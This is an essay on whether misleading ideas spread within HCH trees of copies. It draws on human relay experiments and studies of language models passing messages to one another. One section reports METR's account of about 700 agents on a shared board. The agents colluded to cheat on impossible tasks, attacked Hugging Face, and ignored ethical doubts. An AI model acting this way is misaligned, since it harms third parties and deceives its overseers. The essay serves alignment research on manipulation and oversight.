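Chains leave out the main feature of HCH, which is that a question is divided among people who each see only a small part of it. Ought tested this kind of division with paid participants in 2019. A judge who could read no more than 650 characters had to answer a question such as what a critic thought of an album. Two experts had read the whole review, and one of them was trying to mislead the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each went to a new judge, who had to choose between the two experts' answers in the same way.

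Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) says that the organisation had not yet shown that its approach works reliably. Ought had expected participants to discover good strategies by themselves, given rules and feedback, but concluded that this was not the most effective way to develop such strategies. This is a concern for HCH, where a copy who answers badly never finds out and cannot try again.

Ought (2020) then tested the simpler task of judging a finished argument one step at a time. Experts read film reviews and wrote claims about them that were almost certainly true or almost certainly false. They supported each claim with subclaims and short quotes, and a second expert added quotes that undermined the argument. Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely its conclusion was. The method accepted a claim only if every step in its argument passed. The analysis covered 49 claims,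 24 of them true, and 2,722 judgments.

Judges who saw only the claim did no better than guessing. With the full arguments, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69 per cent. That figure is favourable because Ought chose the pass mark after seeing the results. Two other ways of combining the same judgments gave 59 and 55 per cent. Without the middle layer of subclaims, accuracy was 65 per cent, and Ought could not tell whether the extra layer had helped.

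The best setting came close to giving the most sceptical judge a veto over each step. This helped because the judges disagreed widely and, on average, tended to believe even the false claims. Copies of one person would mostly agree about a given step, so a veto for the most sceptical of seven copies would add much less.

The judges' mistakes are more informative than their scores. With a middling pass mark, they accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they had overlooked that a piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the characters "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", which sounds like teenagers. The whole review made it clear that they were older, since one had finished college, but the expert arguing against the claim couldn't find a short quote that showed it. Many false claims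 were similarly more than 60 per cent likely to be true given the quote, but less than 10 per cent likely given the whole text.

In such cases the message has room for the false impression but not for the correction. The same could happen in the transport tree. "The office hid an overrun" is short enough to fit in every summary, while the explanation that the overrun came from a change in accounting rules takes half a page.

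No judge in the 2020 experiment read another judge's opinion, so a false idea had no way to spread between them. The experiment measured how well people with little context notice a bad argument, which is only one factor in whether they repeat it. In the 2019 version, judges did depend on each other's verdicts, but it included an expert whose job was to deceive them. HCH has no one trying to deceive the others unless a hostile message gets in from outside.

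### What drives human crazes, and what restrains them

The basic version of HCH lacks some of the causes of ideologies and manias among people, but its copies also lack some of the protections that people have.

| Feature | Among people | In a basic tree | Effect on spread in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | People imitate those they admire. | All copies have the same standing. | Weaker |
| Belonging | Shared beliefs win and keep friends. | Copies have no group to join. | Weaker |
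| Punishment of dissent | Doubters can lose friends or jobs. | A copy who disagrees loses nothing. | Weaker |
| Long exposure | People hear a message for years. | A copy works for a day or a few weeks. | Weaker for new ideas |
| Reputation | Spreading nonsense costs credibility. | A copy answers once and is gone. | Stronger |
| Varied minds | Some people are hard to convince. | All copies have the same weaknesses. | Stronger |
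| Contact with the world | Events can prove a belief wrong. | Copies mostly have documents and each other. | Stronger |
| Time | Excitement fades and people learn. | A copy has no earlier round to learn from. | Stronger |

The absence of status may matter less than expected. In a review of research on how culture spreads, Stubbersfield (2022) writes that the content of a message matters at least as much as the prestige of its source when researchers examine both together. *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives* reports that negative emotional content was among the most powerful influences in its stories. Copies might also trust each other more than an admired stranger, because each knows the others mean well.

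The wish to belong and the fear of punishment probably make a larger difference. People often profess a belief they privately doubt because their friends or employer expect it, which leads others to think the belief is widely held. Copies have no reason to pretend, so short-lived scares and rumours are a better comparison for HCH than political or religious movements. A rumour can spread within days among people who have no obligations to each other. Limited exposure protects copies only against new ideas, so if the person being copied has spent twenty years in a movement, every copy starts out believing in it.

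In Acerbi's data, people were a third less willing to share an item with friends than anonymously. They may have been protecting their reputations, or they may have thought their friends would not care about the story. If reputation explains the difference, copies would lack that restraint, but they would also have nobody to impress with a sensational story.

*Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* provides more direct evidence about the effect of time. Groups played a disaster game over several rounds. When a disaster was coming, false safe signals spread further than true warnings in the first round, but the warnings spread further in later rounds. Experience corrected a bias that would have been dangerous with only one attempt. Every copy in a basic tree is in the same position as a first-round player. The copies could benefit from experience only if the person had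 gained it before the copying, or if they could read how earlier trees had gone wrong.

### Would human researchers go astray too?

The commenter who argued with Steiner about attractors thought imitated researchers would go astray only if the real ones would too. By the same reasoning, a sufficiently reliable imitation with more time to work should find any solution to the alignment problem that the real researchers could plausibly find.

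The commenter listed several ways the argument could fail. The imitation might work differently from real researchers in some important respect. A reliable imitation might also be harder to build than some other solution, because an imitator can't identify which features of a person matter and has to get all of them right. Or there might be so little time left once the imitation was running that it would achieve less than people who had started years earlier.

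Steiner replied to the first of these possibilities by pointing to the single psychology that all the copies share and the narrow messages between them. To address the shared psychology, the commenter suggested including several people, either by imitating a whole group at once or by letting imitated individuals talk through a fixed channel such as a forum. The group could even include everyone who works on AI safety. That would restore some of the disagreement that made the veto useful in Ought's experiment, but not all of it, since people in one field share training and assumptions.

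The commenter would not go as far as including the whole world, because that would probably include a hostile AI. A model that predicts what people will write has to give some probability to a hostile AI having taken control of their world, so its predictions could contain messages from that AI. The commenter later decided that this problem was more serious than it had first seemed. The danger grows with the probability of such a takeover at the time and with how much the imitation multiplies the people's work.

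To address the narrow messages, the commenter suggested that each imitated researcher spend one week studying the previous results and another extending them, or longer if two weeks was too short. Some intuitions that the earlier researcher never managed to write down would be lost. The commenter also agreed that dividing a problem among people who each see a small part of it is a big departure from ordinary research, and proposed avoiding it. Instead, a model would imitate researchers directly and consult a real person whenever its plausible hypotheses about what that person would do disagreed. It would need to ask less often as it learned. So far this works only in a theoretical model that nobody could feasibly run.

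Steiner accepted that all these problems have fairly obvious solutions if the imitations are really human. He thought they would be harder to solve for the approximations that IDA produces.

The commenter's argument is most convincing for a mixed group whose members work for long periods and read each other's full notes. HCH is a tree of copies of one person who exchange short answers, which the commenter says is a different way of working. The comparison also leaves out the external checks on human researchers. A fashion in a research field can last for years, but in that time experiments fail, students lose interest and people from other fields object. An imitated group could hold the equivalent of a thousand years of discussion before anyone outside the group read any of it.

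## What happens when copies of one language model pass messages to each other?

An experimenter can start a hundred exact copies of a language model, which is impossible with people, and restrict them to exchanging text. If a strange idea spreads among the copies, the experimenter can run everything again with one sentence changed.

These experiments are the closest available evidence about HCH, but they are indirect. HCH consists of copies of a person, while the experiments use language models, whose habits come partly from training that rewards a polite and helpful tone. Most of the experiments use chains, pairs or small teams instead of trees, and most of the models date from 2023 or 2024. The evidence bears more directly on IDA, whose copies are also models.

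### Fifty retellings

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, tested language models in chains like those in which people retold stories. One instance of a model received a text and an instruction and wrote a new text. A fresh instance then received that new text with the same instruction, and so on for 50 steps. The instruction was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it, or to continue it. Six models, three instructions, 20 starting texts and five runs of each combination made 1,800 chains. Software scored every text for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

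Toxicity fell almost to zero within a few steps, whatever the starting text. Positivity changed little when the models had to rephrase, but shifted under the two freer instructions. Texts became shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and longer with GPT-4o mini.

To measure these pulls, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line for each combination of model, instruction and property:

final score = *I* + *s* × starting score

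Differences between the starting texts last until the end if *s* is 1 and disappear if *s* is 0. They call 1 − *s* the strength of the attractor. Its position is *I*/(1 − *s*), the score at which a chain would end where it started. If *I* is 0.4 and *s* is 0.2, the attractor is at 0.5 and has a strength of 0.8. A text that starts at 0.1 then ends at 0.42, and one that starts at 0.9 ends at 0.58.

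Every combination had an attractor by this definition. Attractors were strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it, and they were stronger for toxicity than for the other three properties. But this measure of strength only shows how little the end of a chain depends on its start, so an attractor would count as strong even if the final texts varied widely for unrelated reasons. It is clear only for toxicity that the scores also clustered closely around one value. With the two Llama 3 models, positivity scores clustered around two values, which a single straight line cannot describe.

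A parent in HCH who condenses a leaf's report is doing something much like rephrasing. A copy who uses several reports to answer a different question has more freedom, so their messages should drift faster. The rephrasing chains give some reassurance about Steiner's worry that an emotional style could spread, because positivity stayed roughly the same for 50 steps and the largest tree discussed so far has only ten levels. But none of the four scores measures truth, so the messages could keep their tone even if every fact in them became wrong.

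Testing only single answers can also lead a developer to choose the wrong model for a long chain. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's output was less toxic than the smaller Llama 3 model's after one step, but the Llama model's output was much less toxic than Mistral-7B's after nine.

Training can shift the attractors. Perez and colleagues compared models before and after fine-tuning into assistants, and found that it seemed to strengthen the pull on toxicity and weaken the pull on difficulty. They suggest the difference may be because people strongly and uniformly dislike toxic text. In IDA, each round of training could shift the attractors again, so a test of one version might not apply to the next.

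Perez and colleagues cite chains run by Acerbi and Stubbersfield in 2023, in which a model favoured negative and threatening information much as people do, so the drift is not always towards pleasantness. They also cite work by Chuang and colleagues in which models, unlike people, had a strong bias towards facts. Chains of models may therefore share some weaknesses of human chains and avoid others.

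### Two copies with nothing to do

The best-known case of convergence is in Anthropic's May 2025 system card (a report on a model's testing and safety) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Testers let instances of Claude talk to each other, and long interactions consistently drifted towards consciousness, existential questions and spiritual themes, according to the passage quoted in Stuff's *AI models might be drawn to spiritual bliss* (2025). Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state.

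Jake Eaton, who interviewed Bowman and Fish in *Claude Finds God*, described the "spiritual bliss" state as a feedback loop that two Claudes enter after enough turns and that sounds a lot like Buddhism. A forum comment, *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, says it happens in roughly 100 per cent of open-ended interactions between two copies of Claude 4. In its sample transcript, the two instances thank each other, say "Namaste", and then write only stage directions for silence and stillness.

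This looks like one of Steiner's attractors. But the "open-ended" condition matters a great deal, because Perez and colleagues found stronger attraction when models had more freedom, and two instances with no task have as much freedom as possible. A copy who has to estimate construction costs has a reason to change the subject.

The instances also saw the whole conversation at every turn, so each mystical message made further ones more likely. The same could happen in the long conversations of strong HCH, but it is unlikely in basic HCH.

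A parent would notice if a leaf answered a question about rails with a blessing. It would be harder to notice two copies becoming steadily more cautious, or more approving of each other's reasoning, because each message would look like good work. Testers wouldn't find such a state by reading single answers either, since the Claude conversations took many turns to reach one.

### Teams with one faulty member

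Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, tested how well different arrangements of agents withstand a bad contribution. They took six existing systems for making language models work together, two for each of three arrangements, and made one agent in each faulty without telling the others. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and the tasks were programming, trick arithmetic questions, translation, and judging which of two chatbots gave the better reply.

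| Arrangement | How messages travel | Average drop in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Agents exchange views, and a higher agent judges or directs them. | 5.5% |
| Flat | Agents talk to each other, with nobody in charge. | 10.5% |
| Linear | Each agent hands its work to the next. | 23.7% |

The result seems to favour trees. Huang and colleagues think the hierarchical systems did best because the higher agent always saw several versions of the answer from agents working on the same problem. But the root of the transport tree got only one answer about cost and had nothing to compare it with.

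The arrangements differed in the faulty agent's role as well as in their shape. In the linear systems, the faulty agent wrote the program, and only a tester came after it. In one of the hierarchical systems, it was one of two debaters in front of a judge. A faulty programmer probably does more damage than a faulty debater in any arrangement, and two systems of each type are too few to separate the effect of role from the effect of shape.

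The type of task also mattered. Performance fell by 22.6 per cent in programming but only 4.7 per cent in translation, because a small error that would break a program can leave a sentence readable. However, Huang and colleagues write that other agents often overlooked errors in the more subjective tasks, which have no strict standard of correctness. A persuasive false idea about a transport plan would be easy to overlook for the same reason.

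Deliberate errors occasionally helped. In the debating system, they raised GPT-3.5's performance on the chatbot comparisons by up to 12.1 per cent, perhaps because they gave the other agents something to argue about.

Huang and colleagues also tried telling every agent to challenge what it received and adding an inspector that reviewed and corrected messages. Together, these remedies recovered up to 96.4 per cent of the lost performance in the two most vulnerable systems. But the experimenters had planted these errors, so the inspector did not necessarily share whatever weakness would have caused them. An inspector running the same model as the agents would probably do worse against an idea that appeals to every copy.

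### What a coordinator catches

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) kept more conditions constant in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, all with the same tools, instructions and computing budget. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the six sets of tasks included web research, financial analysis, programming and planning in a game.

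In the paper's "independent" teams, the agents never communicate, and a final step merges their work. In its "centralised" teams, a coordinator checks each agent's work before combining it. By the paper's measure, independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralised teams by a factor of 4.4.

The figure of 17.2 shows what happens when no agent checks a mistake before it reaches the result. It doesn't measure contagion, because no idea can spread between agents that never communicate. Isolating siblings prevents echoes and cascades, as the models of the tree suggested, but it leaves all the checking to the parent. Like the coordinator, a parent in HCH can read the answers, notice contradictions and ask again before writing its own.

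*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) models the difference. In its model, each of *n* workers makes an error with a small probability *p*, a coordinator catches each error with probability *d*, and any uncaught error spoils the result. The probability of failure is about *np* without the coordinator and about *np*(1 − *d*) with it. The two error figures differ by a factor of 3.9, so under this model the coordinator would have to catch about 74 per cent of errors.

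In the model, the workers err independently and the coordinator catches every kind of error equally well. Neither is likely among copies. Suppose a parent catches 90 per cent of chance errors but none that come from a shared weakness, and a fifth of all errors are shared. The parent then catches 72 per cent overall, almost the same as in the model, but most of the errors it misses are shared. The model also implies that a team can't amplify errors by a factor greater than its number of workers, so a figure of 17.2 would require at least 18 workers, unless Kim and colleagues count errors differently.

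Fewer errors did not always mean better work. Centralised teams beat a single agent by 80.8 per cent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. On planning in the game, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. Error amplification was not a significant factor in the statistical model that Kim and colleagues used to predict performance. They suggest that teams did poorly partly because they had to compress what each agent knew into short messages, a problem HCH shares.

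### Conventions that nobody chose

Copies that show no preference when tested alone can develop one together. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 instances of a model play a naming game. In each round, two random instances each picked one of ten letters. They gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each instance could see its last five rounds, but its instructions didn't mention that it belonged to a group.

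With three of the four models, all 24 instances were using the same letter by about round 15. The fourth, an older Llama 2 model, took longer. Groups of up to 200 instances reached agreement about as quickly.

Some letters won far more often than others, whereas each should win equally often if the instances had no preferences. In two of the models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instances with no history showed no significant preference among the ten letters in their first choices, so the group's preference must have developed during play.

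Ashery and colleagues traced it in a simpler game with only two letters, M and Q. In one example, an instance had tried each letter once and failed to match its partner both times. It then chose M 84.8 per cent of the time. An unbiased model would have chosen Q equally often when M and Q were swapped throughout that history, but this one did so only 45.1 per cent of the time. The model was therefore biased in how it reacted to certain histories, which a test of first choices could not have shown. Once M started to win a little more often, successful matches reinforced its lead, because an instance that had matched in the first round kept its letter 99.4 per cent of the time.

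Interviewing the person, or one copy, might therefore miss leanings in HCH that appear only after copies exchange messages. These leanings would have less chance to grow in the basic tree, since copies get no reward for agreeing, don't meet again and have evidence to consult, whereas no evidence could show that M is a more correct name than Q. A strong HCH with a shared memory would be more exposed, especially in arbitrary matters such as how to phrase a question or what a report should contain.

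Ashery and colleagues then added instances that always played the other letter. Once this minority was large enough, the whole group switched to its letter. A smaller minority was enough when the group had settled on a letter it tended to disfavour. Such a minority is unlikely to arise among exact copies of one person, but it could enter from outside.

Other researchers objected that the models might be repeating what they had learned from published work on such games. Ashery and colleagues responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), but agreed that more work is needed. Memorised papers could explain why the instances coordinated at all, but they explain less well why M beats Q, since the theory treats all names alike.

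### Seven hundred agents join an attack

In July 2026, a much larger group of copies exchanged messages outside any planned experiment. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, sent over 70,000 messages and files through a shared message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Around 95 per cent of those involved were instances of one internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

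Each agent had a task in a test of hacking skills, and many of the tasks were impossible. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and used the board to work on this together. At first, about 20 per cent of the agents on the board had anything to do with Hugging Face. Then one agent reported a way in, and another repeated it successfully and posted the result. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent joined it, most of them quickly, though some may have taken part only briefly.

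METR had AI agents read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label the motives they found. Each of the 100 agents could have more than one motive.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the program that would score its work | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining access or tools for everyone on the board | 66 |
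| Seeing what might turn up | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restoring or replacing the software it had been told to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR did not check these labels in detail, and what an agent writes in its reasoning may not be what caused its behaviour.

The most common motive rested partly on a false belief that the scoring program would check how agents had obtained their answers and reject those who had cheated. OpenAI had set up no such check, and agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had already worked out by cheating. They had got the idea from a published paper about the test, and agents on the board also told newcomers about it as a fact. An agent normally could not test the belief, because submitting an answer ended its run. The error could have started with one careless reader, and it shaped the work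 of hundreds of copies.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR describes one agent that called the activity malicious and decided not to take part. Agents could also restrain each other. When one asked the board whether to email a researcher for access to some data, another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first dropped the plan.

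HCH would lack much of what made this incident possible. These agents had a strong incentive to cheat, could act on the outside world and could all read the same board. The basic tree has no such board, though Zhu's version of strong HCH has a similar shared memory. The incident weakens the reassuring idea that copies, unlike people, have no group to belong to. These agents wrote about their "peers" and the "collective", and some risked failing their own tasks to help. Their training may have contributed, since an OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases.

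### Contagion or separate arrival?

Identical agents in the same situation tend to come up with the same ideas, so hundreds of them doing the same thing can look like contagion even when they haven't influenced each other. Nearly all of these agents were copies of one model trying to find out how the scoring worked. Some might have attacked Hugging Face even if they hadn't read any of the others' messages.

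Messages can also have an effect without persuading anyone. An agent that was already looking for a way in needed only to learn that one existed. The jump from 20 to over 90 per cent followed a confirmed result, which suggests that information played a large part. The remark that peers were "doing it" and the 25 agents with assignments suggest that social influence also played some part. METR's data cover only agents that used the board, so there is no comparison group to separate these causes.

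Small details can sometimes show whether an idea was copied. As the board filled up, one agent created a personal mailbox for replies, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent created an "inbox" for the same reason. METR believes that this agent had not seen the first one's mailbox. Several hours after that, a third agent inspected an inbox and wrote in its reasoning that it would adopt the new convention. METR could distinguish the two separate inventions from the later copying only because it had the agents' reasoning as well as their messages.

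Such details are weaker evidence among copies than among people. If two students make the same odd spelling mistake, a teacher suspects that one copied from the other. But two instances of one model could easily make the same mistake independently, as could two copies of one person in a tree.

An experiment would give a clearer answer. Let *q*₀ be the share of copies that adopt an idea without reading about it, and *q*₁ the share that adopt it after reading a message. If the message deters no one from adopting the idea, it causes (*q*₁ − *q*₀)/*q*₁ of the adoptions among its readers. With *q*₁ = 0.9, that is 78 per cent if *q*₀ = 0.2, but 11 per cent if *q*₀ = 0.8, in which case stopping the message would hardly help. The 20 per cent on the board can't serve as *q*₀, because those agents had been reading each other's messages.

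Adding a third group can separate the effect of information from that of persuasion. In the transport example, some copies would get a question about risk with no mention of the transport office. Others would get the same question plus a plain statement that the office changed its forecast before an election, and the rest would read that fact in the leaf's alarmed words. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the fact, and comparing the last two would show the effect of the alarmed wording. Each copy would have to work alone so that the groups couldn't influence each other.

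Researchers could run this cheaply with any available language model, but not currently with the main model from the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI has deactivated and withdrawn from research.

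## Which designs would limit the spread, and what does each cost?

Some precautions are fairly easy. Copies can word their questions neutrally, send them all out at once and name their sources, which prevents most echoes between branches. But a persuasive remark can still travel straight up from a leaf to the root. The more ambitious designs restrict what a copy reads, compare several answers, mix different people or bring in evidence from outside the tree.

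### Splitting questions until they are harmless

Christiano's main proposal is security amplification, in which a group splits each question into pieces too simple to mislead any of its members. He uses "attack" to mean a sequence of messages that makes a copy stop cooperating. If the splitting works, an attack on the group has to be more complicated than an attack on one person. Christiano hoped to repeat the step until nobody could find an attack in practice.

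This requires a measure of complexity. Christiano imagined picking questions at random by many harmless methods, such as thinking of an event in his life and asking about it. If *µ*(*Q*) is the probability that he picks question *Q*, its complexity is

*k*(*Q*) = −log *µ*(*Q*)

(This *µ* is unrelated to the invention rate in the models of spread.) With logarithms to base 2, a question that he would pick once in 1,024 draws has a complexity of 10 bits.

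Half of the time, he picks a random question and then one of the *N* sub-questions that come up in answering it. Suppose the sub-question *Q*′ can come up under several parent questions *Q*₁, *Q*₂ and so on. The chance of reaching it through *Q*₁ is ½ × *µ*(*Q*₁) × 1/*N*, so in total

*µ*(*Q*′) ≥ Σ *µ*(*Q*ᵢ) / 2*N*

The sub-question is therefore simpler than all its parents if each parent contributes less than 1/(2*N*) of the sum. This means someone who sees only the sub-question must not be able to guess which parent it came from. With 16 sub-questions per question, each must omit about 5 bits of information about its parent.

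In the transport tree, *N* is 3 and the limit is one sixth. "What does a kilometre of rail cost?" might have a hundred equally likely parent questions, so it is at least 4 bits simpler than any of them. "What has the office hidden about the cost of rails?" might have only two likely parents, both about forged figures, so nothing guarantees that it is simpler. Loaded questions tend to fail the condition because they contain so much information about their parents.

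Christiano was certain that this was not the right definition and expected a better one. He said he would be happy with security against adversaries no smarter than the best AI the available computing resources could produce. Dai didn't see how this made the problem easier, since testers can't find weaknesses that only a more intelligent adversary would discover. Christiano hoped to make harmful messages too hard to find, even if some still existed.

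### How little is little enough?

William Saunders, an alignment researcher, converted Christiano's safe number of possible queries, 10^8, and his unsafe one, 10^30, into approximate message lengths.

| Kind of message | 10^8 possibilities | 10^30 possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any phrase from a vocabulary of 10,000 words | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any string of lower-case letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
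| Any image in 16 shades of grey | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

The figures for English assume text so predictable that each word adds less than three bits. The cost copy's answer, "The buses for the first twenty years, the tram after that", has eleven words, which puts it at the safe limit. The half page of reasoning behind it would exceed even the unsafe limit.

In what Saunders calls low-bandwidth oversight, copies can read only messages from a fixed, finite list, though they can pass on references to other material without opening it. In high-bandwidth oversight, a copy has between 15 minutes and a day and can read as much of the question and the replies as time allows. Saunders warns that one corrupted copy could easily spread the corruption in a high-bandwidth design, and that a larger tree is more likely to contain such a copy.

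If the list of possible messages is finite, developers could record the person's response to each one and use this lookup table in place of the person. A table is easier to inspect than a person. At the rate Christiano assumed for writing test questions, 500 people could work through 10^8 entries in a year, but nobody could work through 10^30. However, a low-bandwidth tree could do only the tasks that can be done by consulting such a table any number of times.

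Dai used translation as an example of what this loses. People translate a sentence by reading it, using knowledge they can't fully put into words. If each copy sees only a fragment, none of them can use that knowledge. Christiano accepted this loss. He wrote that after enough splitting, the system might know no French and could only recommend consulting a dictionary. He hoped it could make up for lost skills by learning to use outside sources, including human experts.

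Dai thought that the same problem affects the skills that make a copy helpful, such as seeing that a request is ambiguous or sensing what the user would object to. Learning these from outside experts would bring back the original dilemma. If the experts see large pieces of text, a message might corrupt them, and if they see small pieces, they can't use their full knowledge. Noticing manipulation may be another such skill, since a copy who sees only ten words of a report can't tell that its alarmed tone doesn't match its ordinary figures.

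Christiano had some evidence that small pieces can be enough. He played three rounds of a game in which two debaters argued about what an image showed. One debater might say it was a cat because it had pointy ears, then defend this with a claim about the angle between two lines, and so on down to a single pixel, the only one the judge could look at. He believed the honest debater could win quite easily. If so, a tree could classify an image that no copy had seen, though by explicit argument instead of ordinary sight.

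Trials with people are less encouraging. Ought ran relays in which each person worked on a programming problem for a few minutes and left notes for the next. Beforehand, Shah predicted that one problem would take a relay more than 50 times as long as one person working alone, or about 1,500 people with ten minutes each, and might never get solved. He later wrote that he had anticipated the results, and that he would have been much more optimistic with half an hour per person. A commenter with experience of engineering teams wrote that dividing work this way fails partly because the best solution to a problem with a laser is sometimes a different algorithm, which only someone who understands both would see.

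Saunders thought people often misjudged the approach because of the difference between the two kinds of oversight. High-bandwidth oversight seems plausible because it works roughly as people do, but Christiano's optimism was mainly about the low-bandwidth kind. Counting both as reasons for confidence combines evidence about two different systems. Saunders still thought high-bandwidth oversight might be useful on limited tasks and for a limited time, while researchers look for something safer.

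### Judging an argument without reading it

Even when copies are strictly limited in how much they can read, their task may involve a hundred pages of accounts. Christiano's meta-execution handles this by showing a copy a short text in which labels such as [x] stand for other messages or copies. The copy can open a label, create a new copy, send a message, or reply, and they can use labels in anything they write. Each copy has a budget of steps to share with the copies they consult, which keeps the computation finite.

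In one of Christiano's examples, a person behaves badly whenever they read the phrase "not playing solitaire". The first copy therefore gets "the sentence with list of words [x]" instead of the sentence. Other copies each see one word and answer questions about it. Together the copies can work out what the sentence means, although none of them has read it. They also vary their wording at random, which makes it hard for an outsider to get them to write the phrase to each other.

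A persuasive argument is harder to stop because it is still persuasive after rewording. A copy could ask whether [x] follows from [a] and [b], and leave it to other copies to read the claims behind the labels. In the transport tree, [a] might be that the office changed its forecast before an election, [b] that offices that do this usually forge figures, and [x] that this office forged its figures. The copy who checks the logic doesn't see the story, and another can check [b], the weak point, separately.

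Christiano also suggested treating a copy's reaction as only one piece of evidence. Without reading the leaf's memo, a parent could learn that a copy who read it now thinks the forgery is extremely urgent. The parent could then give other copies the same facts in different words and see whether they react the same way. If an argument survived every such check, it would be unclear whether it was misleading at all.

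These methods take many more steps than reading a page. They also depend on restraint, because a copy who opens every label reads the whole argument. Christiano spent a while one summer trying out meta-execution and became more optimistic that it could make people harder to mislead, though he was unsure whether it was a practical way to write software. He also proposed a direct test of whether people could make decisions this way without any of them encountering a particular simple idea that someone was trying to slip in. He later wrote that the basic approach still seemed plausible but that meta-execution clearly couldn't work on its own.

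### Harmless parts, harmful whole

Splitting questions can also cause trouble even when no message is misleading. In an example of Christiano's, a copy asks what the user wants, then asks another copy which behaviour is best according to those values. Suppose the first answer is that residents want shorter journeys, and the second is that journeys would be shortest if the city removed half the stops. Both answers are sensible, but the plan is based on a rough description of what residents want and doesn't allow for them to correct it. Christiano's remedy was to ask what to do given a best guess about the user's values. That leaves room to check the guess with the user, but the copy asking the question has to know that the wording matters.

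ARC, an alignment research organisation, describes a similar mistake in the study of trained models. Someone worried that a model is only pretending to share its developers' goals might examine it one neuron at a time, since no single neuron can deceive anyone. This would fail because deception arises from how the parts interact. In a tree, copies who check a message fragment by fragment might likewise find nothing wrong with any fragment.

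The problem gets worse as the pieces get smaller. Wentworth pointed out that HCH could do almost anything if each person acted as a single transistor in a computer running a powerful AI. Each person's work would be harmless, but their good intentions would have no influence on the AI. Low-bandwidth oversight doesn't go that far, but tighter limits bring the tree closer to this case.

### Outvoting a copy who fails by chance

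Reliability amplification protects against a different problem, in which a copy fails for reasons the others don't share. If each of three copies independently fails on one day in a million, at least two will fail together on about three days in a trillion. A vote among the three comes close to that failure rate only if two working copies can usually agree with each other and recognise the third's bad proposal.

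A long task makes this harder. Suppose three copies write the cost report in stages. One plans to compare the designs by cost per passenger, another by cost per kilometre, and the third by total cost. They vote on the first stage and select one plan, but perhaps only its author knows how to finish it. If that copy later picks up a strange idea, the others can't easily take over. Christiano therefore wanted the copies to work out a shared plan that any of them could continue, which leaves each with less time to think about the question itself.

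The copies must also be about equally capable, because a much more capable one could sway the other two. Copies of one person start out equally capable, but if one of them has read an argument that a powerful AI wrote to persuade them, that copy in effect argues as skillfully as the AI.

Voting doesn't help if the same message misleads all three copies. One commenter expected failures to depend on what a copy had read, and asked why they would be random. Christiano treated that case as a matter for security amplification.

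### Several people instead of one

A commenter on Wentworth's post suggested replacing the single person with a team, such as Wentworth, Yudkowsky, Christiano and Dai, or whichever group seemed least likely to fall for the same persuasive ideas. The commenter added that different levels of the tree could use different people.

To illustrate what this might achieve, suppose a misleading idea persuades one person in ten and a surprising but true one persuades nine in ten. Each idea has to pass through five levels, and a given person always reacts the same way.

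| Who is in the chain | Misleading idea gets through | True idea gets through |
|---|---|---|
| One person at every level | 10% | 90% |
| Two people, alternating between levels | 1% | 81% |
| Five different people | 0.001% | 59% |
| The same team of four at every level, three of whom must agree | 0.4% | 95% |

Changing people between levels blocks both kinds of idea. The team does better than one person in both columns because its members can outvote a gullible or stubborn colleague. But if any single member could pass an idea on, misleading ideas would get through 34 per cent of the time. The figures assume that members judge independently. In a real team, the first to be persuaded might persuade the rest, and people from one small research community may share the same weakness.

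A mixed tree no longer has one set of values. If the cost copy cares about quiet streets and the risk copy doesn't, the root gets answers based on conflicting priorities and may not know which priorities shaped which answer. HCH was supposed to define one person's considered judgment, and it is unclear whose judgment a mixed tree would produce. Members might also push their own priorities. Shah saw avoiding such politics as a major advantage of using identical copies.

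People who share values can still have a lot to negotiate, as a case from the same discussion shows. During the pandemic, housemates who trusted each other spent hours each week negotiating what each of them could do. They later let everyone do as they liked in return for a dollar per "microcovid", a unit of infection risk, which saved a great deal of negotiation. Dai agreed that prices can help people with common goals, but pointed out that people with different goals have a reason to misstate them. A mixed team would therefore need rules for settling disagreements and some protection against members who exploit the rules.

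Wentworth thought his own copies would do better in something like a simulated society, with small teams working in person, a forum for exchange between teams, and rewards for solving problems. Copies would have much more context than they get from short answers in a tree. But a persuasive idea could also spread by many more routes, since anyone who reads the forum could pick it up directly.

### Letting copies test their claims

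Wentworth and the commenter who imagined copies with their own laboratories agreed that experiments would help. Wentworth added that the people running HCH could experiment on the simulated copies. For example, they might plant a false rumour in one branch and see how far it spreads.

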